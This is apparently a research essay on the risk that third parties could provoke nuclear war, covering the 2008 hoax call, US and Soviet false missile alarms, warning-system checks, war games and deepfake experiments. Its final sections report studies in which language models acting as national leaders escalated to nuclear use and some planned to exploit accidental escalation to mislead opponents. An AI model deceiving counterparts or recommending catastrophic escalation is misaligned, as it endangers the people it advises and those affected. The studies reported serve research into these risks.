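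During the Mumbai crisis, Bill McQuilkin, the US Navy captain who ran the Pentagon's crisis team, wondered whether terrorists might want Pakistan to bring its nuclear weapons out of storage so that they could steal one. There is no evidence that the Mumbai attackers had this in mind. But such a plan would require only an alert, which is much easier to provoke than a nuclear strike. A government that dispersed its weapons as a precaution would make them easier to steal.

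All these explanations treat the militants as independent. India has long accused Pakistan of directing them, and the Stimson Center says that Lashkar-e-Taiba had ties to Pakistan's military and intelligence services. If Pakistani officials ordered an attack, Pakistan was fighting India by proxy and there was no third party. Pakistan denies giving such orders. The US government said soon after Mumbai that it had no evidence of official Pakistani involvement, although it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan at the time.

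The militants' record is therefore better evidence of how India and Pakistan respond to provocation than of how often anyone tries to start a war between them. The hoax caller is the best candidate for a real catalyst, but even if Dawn's investigators were right about him, their findings show only that he wanted to raise tensions. They did not know whether he was acting alone or for Lashkar-e-Taiba.

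### A false story in a quiet month

In 2016, a fake report of an Israeli nuclear threat fooled Pakistan's defence minister. Like the 2008 hoax call, it needed only words and deceived people who could easily have checked it. But Pakistan was not in a crisis with Israel, and Israel's public denial settled the matter. In 2008, Pakistan was already expecting an attack from a neighbour it had fought in several wars, the denial had to go through Washington, and the alarm took about a day to subside.

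The invented threat in 2016 drew a real nuclear warning from a Pakistani cabinet minister. If Israel's leaders had been equally nervous, they would have seen the warning as unprovoked, and checking its source would have confirmed that it was genuine. A forger may therefore have to deceive only one government, because that government's response can alarm the other. There is no sign that the website was trying to start a war, and Modern War Institute presents the story as a warning about misinformation.

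### Cases nobody knows about

No country used a nuclear weapon in any of the five militant crises in the table. This is reassuring, but five crises are too few to show that the risk is low. If each crisis carried the same risk, five crises without nuclear use would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 45 per cent per crisis. With a risk of 5 per cent each time, there would still have been a 77 per cent chance of no nuclear use in all five. The record may also become a poorer guide as the two arsenals change. Yusuf and Zeb warn that India or Pakistan may eventually keep nuclear weapons deployed and ready, which would remove some of the steps that have given their leaders time to think.

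Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because a secret attempt that fails early leaves little to report. The 2008 hoax became public only because it frightened a president and a newspaper found out. Dawn says the authorities marked the file secret, and another year passed before the paper reported the caller's attempt to deceive the Indian foreign minister. If Zardari's staff had called back to check, the hoax might have left only a few crank calls in the logs of three governments.

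## How warning systems test an alarm

Faking a missile attack on the United States would be much harder than fooling Zardari with a hoax call. The fake would have to get past two kinds of sensor, officers at several command posts who compare their screens, and a series of conference calls that includes the president only at the last stage. The officers get plenty of practice at judging alarms, because many harmless events look a little like a missile launch.

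### From the satellite to the president

In 1980, after a run of false alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), described a routine that survives in outline, although most of the equipment has changed. Computers compare the heat that satellites detect with the heat signatures of known missiles. NORAD analyses the satellite and radar data and sends its results to the other command posts, which in 1980 were at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a reserve site in Maryland. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to NORAD and the other three posts.

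Any sign of a threat, or even puzzling data, starts a conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts work out what the sensors have detected. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who can take first steps to protect the forces. Only a missile attack conference includes the president. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes a modern version in which the defense secretary and military advisers give him their assessment of the attack. If he decides to respond, he sends his order through the equipment in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps near him. Officers confirm that the order came from him, but this step does not check whether the attack is real.

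An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and ground radars can confirm it after about ten. A 1975 RAND study, released by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American land-based missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. For them to escape the attack, he would have to decide by about the 23rd minute. That leaves about 13 minutes after radar confirmation for officers to assess the attack, find the president and brief him, and for him to decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have ten minutes at most.

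A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time to check an alarm. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to say a radar had detected such a missile off Oregon. Odom said the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

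### Why the sensors must differ

A real missile attack should trigger both the satellites and the radars, but their mistakes have different causes because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects. Sun glare, the aurora and the afterburners of jet aircraft can produce a suspicious heat signal, but a radar scanning the supposed missile's path will find nothing. In 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Neither the moon nor the dead rocket that caused the Oregon alarm had a burning engine for a satellite to detect.

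American officers call this requirement "dual phenomenology". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored American warning manual from 2011 that retains the requirement. The manual also covers "stereo" viewing, in which two satellites watch the same area from different angles. This improves the estimate of where a missile is going, but it is a weaker check than radar because both satellites detect heat.

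Even perfect agreement between the sensors shows only that missiles are in the air. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four missiles that the Soviet navy had fired from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. Kahn's anonymous submarine would also pass both sensor tests, because its missiles would be real.

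When sensors detect nothing, that is stronger evidence of a false alarm if the supposed attack is large. Burr (2012) reports in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* that American satellites detected about 60 per cent of missile launches in 1978 and 96 per cent in 1980. At the 1978 rate, they would miss a single missile 40 per cent of the time. If each miss were independent, they would miss all of a group of ten about once in 10,000 attacks. They would actually do so more often, because a broken satellite could miss every missile. But if a warning display shows hundreds of missiles and no working satellite detects any, the display is almost certainly wrong.

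Large and small attacks are both hard to fake convincingly. A large false attack is quickly discredited when the sensors that should confirm it detect nothing, and a small one is open to Brodie's objection that no sane enemy would start a nuclear war with a few missiles. A few missiles aimed at the leadership would be harder to dismiss, even for a country with secure forces. A 1978 Pentagon advisory report, which Burr quotes, warned that a president in Washington could command his forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, "but not both".

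### What crews saw on an ordinary day

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Crews evaluated a possible threat to North America about twice a week, and none turned out to be an attack. The president had never had to join a real missile attack conference. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Carter joined a simulated one in October 1977, the first such exercise to include a president.

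Some of these figures vary by source. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, states that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

Crews who see so many harmless alarms learn to expect another one, which protects well against forgery in peacetime but may also make them slow to recognize a real attack. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed in 1979 by "complacency" about false alerts. An article in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* calls for training operators for actual surprise. Such training would improve the detection of attacks, but it could also make a convincing forgery more dangerous.

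### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. Software for testing the computers had fed a simulated attack into the live warning display, which passed it automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong.

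The simulation was realistic enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize it as false, but officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command could also see data straight from the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum, forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, that within 60 seconds officers at both posts had noticed things that could not be true of a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars were working too but had found none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display.

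Brown said that the threat assessment conference reached a firm conclusion in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. Either answer would have come soon enough for a president facing missiles from Russia. But if the submarine missiles had been real and launched from close to the coast, some might have landed by then.

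Ten fighters took off in the meantime. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not aboard. According to Brown, no nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert.

Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, told a more frightening story. In his memoirs, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski believes the president will have three to seven minutes to decide. He is a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom calls a third time to say other warning systems have detected nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and may have attached it to the wrong incident, because the hour and the changing missile counts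 fit an alarm in June 1980 better. If the story is broadly right, comparing sensors stopped the false report in this case too, just before it reached the president.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

To check that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

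At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing. The controller still ordered crews to board their bombers and start the engines, because the bombers would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. The command's display cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display also began to show submarine-launched missiles.

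Hart and Goldwater gave three reasons why officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But calling the conference set off the usual precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

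Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper (Budura, 1980), also records a smaller false warning on 28 May, which evidently had not led anyone to fix the problem before the June alarms.

As part of the fixes, NORAD added a display showing what its equipment was sending to the other posts, which it had previously been unable to see. It also stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. Strategic Air Command, which had been alerting its bombers at any indication of an attack, told its duty officers to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data under most conditions. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD also spent $16 million to move software testing to a separate site.

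### How close these alarms came

These alarms were unplanned tests of what happens when false data enter a warning system. None led to a launch, and in every case people found the error by checking evidence that had not passed through the faulty part. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. An article in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, cites their report to dispute later claims of a near miss, and its author knows of no president since who has had to consider using nuclear weapons because of a warning.

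Officials from the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, were less reassuring, testifying in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The disagreement is mostly about what counts as close. Starting a bomber's engines is still far from dropping a bomb, and commanders can recall a bomber after takeoff, but not a missile after launch. Precautions that the other side can see are more worrying. When journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw signs of the American alert and responded with their own, a defense official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

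The 1980 alarms are weak evidence of how officers would handle a deliberate forgery, because a forger would presumably avoid the random numbers and contradictory displays that gave the officers two of their three reasons for disbelief. The 1979 alarm is better evidence because military planners had designed the false attack to look real, and officers elsewhere still recognized it as false within a minute. But the error had not affected the sensors or their direct lines to the command posts, so the incident provides little evidence about a forgery that also affected those. Such a forgery would be much harder to arrange.

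Some insiders doubted that even a well-run warning system could justify a launch. In 1979 Odom advised against a plan to fire land-based missiles while under attack, because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Paul Nitze, who had advised presidents on nuclear strategy since the 1940s, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Brown supported keeping the option because he thought it would deter a Soviet attack. President Reagan's policy in 1981 was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, without relying on it irrevocably.

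### Russia and China

Soviet leaders did not at first think launch on warning was possible, because their warning systems were too poor. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as those systems improved. In 2018 President Putin made remarks suggesting that Russia still has this posture.

In the best-known Soviet false alarm, on 26 September 1983, satellites reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off high clouds. Tensions were high; a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as false before radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, partly because he thought the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles.

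When the Soviet Union collapsed, several of its warning radars ended up outside Russia, and most of its satellites were near or past the end of their working lives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). Russia has since built new radars on its own territory and begun launching a new generation of satellites. If it lost its satellites again, it would have only radar, and perhaps half as much warning of missiles from the United States. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and American officials told Kyiv that they were concerned. A third party had weakened Russia's ability to check whether another nuclear power was attacking it, though there is no sign that Ukraine meant to set Russia against the United States.

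Russia inherited Perimeter, a backup system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders, a few officers in a bunker could order retaliation. This gives leaders less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because killing them would not prevent retaliation. If the conditions do include nuclear explosions, a forged radar picture would not meet them, but a real bomb set off anonymously might meet one.

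China is moving towards launch on warning, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's latest annual report on China, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three or four minutes. Large radars provide a second source of warning. The same Pentagon report, according to the Heritage Foundation, estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missile silos and describes a December 2024 exercise in which China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession.

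China therefore has the equipment for a two-sensor rule, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't have one. Chinese military researchers are more interested in data fusion, in which software combines readings from many sensors into a single judgement. Fusion is faster and can keep working when one sensor fails. But officers who see only the combined result may not notice when the satellites report an attack and the radars do not, which is the kind of disagreement that showed the American alarm of 1979 was false.

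The evidence for this is indirect. Richter and Tom rely on technical papers and military writings, which may not reflect operating rules, and they admit that the system's secrecy makes it hard to judge with confidence. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese texts on artificial intelligence, in which Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. Some Chinese experts share the American concern. One wrote in the military's newspaper in 2021 that the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 were a reason not to automate retaliation.

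### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have much less time. A short-range missile on its lowest-energy path flies for roughly √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Over the 690 kilometres between Delhi and Islamabad, that is about 375 seconds, or a little over six minutes. The powered part of the flight adds perhaps another minute. In 1979, American officers took about that long to agree that an attack warning was false, with satellites, radars and four command posts to help them. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have satellites that watch for missile launches, although India has built long-range radars for missile defence.

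The 2011 American manual that Hayes studied treats warnings of attacks on forces overseas differently from warnings of attacks on North America. Because shorter-range missiles arrive quickly, commanders overseas want the fastest possible report and accept that more reports will be false. That is sensible when the response is to take shelter or fire interceptors, but a country that launched nuclear weapons on equally hasty warnings would be very easy to deceive.

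India and Pakistan avoid this danger for now mainly because they keep their nuclear forces several steps from use and could hardly launch within six minutes. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, which crashed after less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Better sensors could make the two countries safer if their leaders used them to rule out false reports. But if leaders used them to justify keeping missiles ready to launch, a forged warning, which would achieve little today, would become a threat.

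### What auditors say about computers

No intruder caused the 1979 and 1980 alarms. GAO found that NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and that the Pentagon had made NORAD use standard machines that were inadequate. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the computers were still incompatible in 1985 and false events had not stopped. A year later, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of their report, the auditors found that the four main command centres did not process and display warning data identically. Differences between the displays had helped officers spot the error in June 1980, but officers may learn to ignore such differences if they are routine.

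More recent assessments focus on the risk of deliberate interference. Dunnmon (2016) noted that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's 2014 defence review had both emphasized cyber threats to nuclear command. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in weapons under development. Its audit covered American weapons in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the warning system. The same year Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a research institute in London, judged that attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems were relatively likely and becoming more so.

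In 2018, a study group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, examined almost exactly this danger in a scenario where a false indication of nuclear attack appeared during a crisis. The group concluded that technical defences could not remove the risk, and it recommended giving leaders more time to decide. None of these public studies shows that an outsider has ever put a false attack on a nuclear power's warning screens. The studies could not have included the most important evidence, which would be the results of secret tests on the systems themselves.

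Defenders of the existing systems reply that much of the equipment is isolated from public networks and too old for most hackers to understand. Until 2019, an American system for sending messages to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Isolation does keep out most intruders, but it gives less protection against somebody with legitimate access or against faults already inside the system. Old equipment also breaks down. Hayes cites testimony that ageing fans at Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, caught fire about once a month until 2010.

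The US warning system is losing the protection its age provided. Cortino and Murphy describe a system of more than 250 components whose communications are moving to internet-like networks and digital services that may not have been tested for every wartime condition. The Space Force is developing four new infrared satellites to replace the present six, plus two to watch the far north. The first launch had slipped to 2026, and the northern pair is scheduled for 2028. Old and new equipment will have to work together for years.

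New equipment may be easier to defend, because engineers can design security into it from the start, and better satellites should make the absence of a detected launch stronger evidence that an alarm is false. But modern networks are also more interconnected. According to CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, nuclear states increasingly rely on the same sensing systems for conventional and nuclear crises. Hayes worries that a mistake in a regional war could now spread quickly through a centralized warning system, whereas in the 1980s the regional commands were more loosely connected.

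### Which checks fail together

Checks fail together when they depend on the same source. In June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both showed missiles because both were receiving messages from the same faulty equipment. Even if the equipment had sent them identical numbers, their agreement would not have been evidence of an attack. Two satellites of the same design, or two displays running the same software, can also share a mistake. So can officers who have all read the same intelligence report predicting an attack. A satellite and a radar are less likely to be wrong together, if their data reach the officers by separate routes.

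The most independent check is to wait for the predicted moment of impact. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions can then show whether any warheads went off, even if the launch data were forged. This was the final check in a false alarm at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) lists among several incidents collected by the political scientist Scott Sagan. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A software test had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The radar belonged to a network the Air Force had improvised for the crisis, and the neighbouring radars that should have checked the report were not working. The predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

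The alarms of 1962 and 1983 show that people can reject a false warning even when they are frightened. But false warnings are harder to reject in a crisis. Sagan argued that the 1979 and 1980 alarms might have gone further if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. During a test, officers would have seen real launches on their screens alongside the false ones. Some safeguards are also designed to be relaxed in a crisis. In the regional warning system Hayes describes, an operator normally must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but the site commander may reduce this to one.

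War could also weaken the check that worked best in 1979. Brown could trust the satellites and radars when they showed no missiles because he knew they were working. If a working sensor misses one attack in twenty, a reading of no missiles cuts the odds of an attack to about a twentieth of their previous level. If there is an even chance that the enemy has already disabled the sensor, the same reading cuts the odds only by about half. In the conventional war that Posen feared, Soviet officers looking at a blank radar screen would have had to decide whether no missiles were coming or the radar had been disabled.

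## War games and experiments on false or doubtful signals

A government that suspects a rival has broken into its nuclear command system has a reason to fire its weapons while it still can. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested whether people would act on that reason. They ran the same war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at military colleges, universities and a weapons laboratory in the United States, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

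### Fear of losing control

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region after stirring up a revolt there. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first. Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Others read an intelligence report that the neighbour had such an attack ready against them. Each team then wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen options.

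| Who could disable the other's nuclear command | Teams on nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, at most ten teams (9 per cent) did, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance. The zeros are more striking, since teams that feared for their own command system did not rush to use their weapons. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious, some because they doubted that the weapons would work. Teams became aggressive when they thought they could disarm the neighbour. Several planned to follow the cyberattack with air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and about 30 per cent of the teams that had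 no such cyberattack included one in their second plan anyway.

This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a third party could provoke a panicked first strike by tampering with a command system. But some of the threatened teams protected themselves by automating retaliation or handing launch authority to lower commanders. One team told those commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, an outsider could trigger retaliation just by disrupting the command system, and the leaders would have no chance to ask who had done it.

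The game had no live opponent, so it could not produce the spiral of precautions that Kahn described. The intelligence report was also accurate and named the right country. Schneider and colleagues were testing how people respond to a real weakness, not a planted one. Discussion within the teams may also have encouraged restraint. One player reported that colleagues had overruled and "impeached" the head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

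### Fifteen minutes and an alarm

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg studied in late 2021 how people respond to a missile warning when they have little time for discussion. Princeton students and Washington policy professionals played the president in a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. Sensors report missiles heading for the United States, and the president has fifteen minutes to respond. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute, IFSH, describes retaliatory options that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Players do not learn whether a technical error or a cyberattack caused the alarm.

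Kütt told The Guardian, in an article reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three strike options they were offered. The newspaper's reporter rejected all three and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal, to go ahead only after the first missiles had landed and proved the attack real. In a seminar announcement, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security said the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would weigh such a decision rationally.

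The options offered may explain part of this. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is an explicit option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. The players in this simulation could refuse the listed options, as the reporter did, but they had to think of doing so themselves. A president's advisers also decide which options to list. Adding "wait for impact" would cost nothing and might protect against a forged warning better than another sensor would.

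The cabinets mostly held back, while the lone presidents mostly fired. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why. The cabinets had hours rather than minutes to decide, worked in groups, and were not told that missiles were already in the air.

### Blame and forged evidence

Some experiments concern the third link, blame. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) surveyed public support for retaliation after cyber and physical attacks, varying the damage, how certain the government was of the culprit, and when it found out. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack. Certainty and timing, which together determined how covert an attack was, mattered more than the damage. If that holds in a real crisis, a catalyst might gain more from a small attack with convincing evidence against the rival than from a large one with none.

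Surveys measure what the public would support, which has little influence on a decision made in ten minutes but more when a government takes two weeks to respond, as India did after the Pahalgam attack. Support also depends on how a survey presents the choice. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the forecast number of American military deaths rose.

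Experiments on deepfakes, which are video or audio forged by AI, test the second link, belief. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people watched genuine and manipulated clips and judged whether the speaker really was the person named. They accepted more than a quarter of the fakes and rejected about 12 per cent of the genuine clips. A viewer was therefore a little over three times as likely to believe a genuine clip as a fake, whereas the imaginary sensor in the earlier example was 950 times as likely to sound during an attack as at other times. Suppose a leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a threatening video is genuine. If an aide as skilled as these viewers judges it genuine, that chance should rise only to about 27 per cent.

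People may be worse at spotting fakes in real conditions, because participants in such studies know that some of the clips are fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) used an online listening game in which half the clips were genuine. Players could replay each clip as often as they liked and saw the right answer after every guess. Zardari had none of these advantages when he took the hoax call in 2008. Rejecting genuine messages is also dangerous, since a leader who has learned to distrust recordings may distrust a rival's sincere denial.

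No published experiment seems to have shown a deepfake to players in a nuclear crisis game. A workshop by the European Leadership Network (2026), a security research group, came closer. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information, some of it produced with AI. They then gave their reflections on how ambiguity and machine-generated advice affect judgement, which could help researchers design an experiment but do not replace one.

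### Language models as national leaders

Several researchers have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

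Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. His count includes every choice at or above the rung called "limited nuclear use", and two of the higher rungs are threats of a strategic strike rather than strikes. The number of games in which weapons actually went off may therefore be lower. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
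| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's fourteen appearances, counting a game against itself as two. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, a rule that simulated accidents turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Under the rule, whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher.

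An accident of this kind is also a false signal, because the opponent saw the action but could not tell that it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The model responsible could have explained the accident in a public statement, much as Schelling wanted governments to do after an unexplained event, but Payne quotes several models that planned to exploit the confusion instead. Gemini, for example, reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, which would help it hold territory.

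Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical use in one appearance out of six and lost every game against the other two models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found the same tendency in a simpler game with four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games and in every game where the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. When the players could communicate, war broke out in 42.5 per cent of games. A missile warning also sets a deadline, so an AI system that gives cautious advice in an open-ended discussion might advise differently with ten minutes left.

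Payne's models played national leaders, none of whom was trying to make two other countries fight, so the games provide no evidence that an AI system could or would try to do this. They are relevant only to how an AI adviser to one of the two target countries might react to a provocation.

### What the rules rewarded

Even that evidence depends heavily on the game's rules. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider. A large enough lead won the game. The rules counted the outcome as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a state that launched alone could win. The rules therefore left out the second-strike force, which Schelling and Brodie thought was the main reason a leader could risk waiting. Nuclear combat wore down both sides'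 armed forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is the scoring, under which a concession would usually have lost ground. The scoring also accounts for much of the deadline effect, because a player that was behind on the last turn would lose anyway, and a nuclear war counted as no worse than any other defeat. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, which also included threats of invasion, regime change and annihilation.

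All three models played under the same rules but behaved differently, so the rules do not fully explain their behavior. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, the game ran for forty turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

One scenario resembled a catalytic plot. The players were told that, according to credible intelligence, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. If both sides believe such a report, each may consider attacking only because it has been warned that the other is about to. Claude saw this problem in a game against Gemini, writing that "both sides may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and chose a less aggressive action. In the game between Gemini and GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. But the players were also told that whoever struck first would probably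 survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Because waiting was so dangerous, the simple launch rule would favour striking on even a slight suspicion. The models also could not investigate the intelligence, which is what a government most needs to do with a forged report.

### Asking the question many times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much lower rates of nuclear use with a different design. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a list. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at up to 22 per cent.

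Much of the difference between 2 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, 47 per cent of games would cross it at least once. A 9 per cent chance per decision would be enough to reach 95 per cent. However, the decisions were not independent, and the two studies mostly used different models.

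Jensen and colleagues also measured something close to the effect of an alarming intelligence report. They added a sentence calling the situation a threat to the nation's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or nuclear use rose by about 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing the country had a larger effect. The average share was 10 per cent when the models advised the United States and 31 per cent when they advised North Korea. That may reflect the countries' real policies, but it also suggests that results for one pair of nuclear powers may not apply to another.

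The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once and got a calm answer would not know whether asking again would have produced a threat. The language used can also affect the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds of rising tension and asked only for the final move. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

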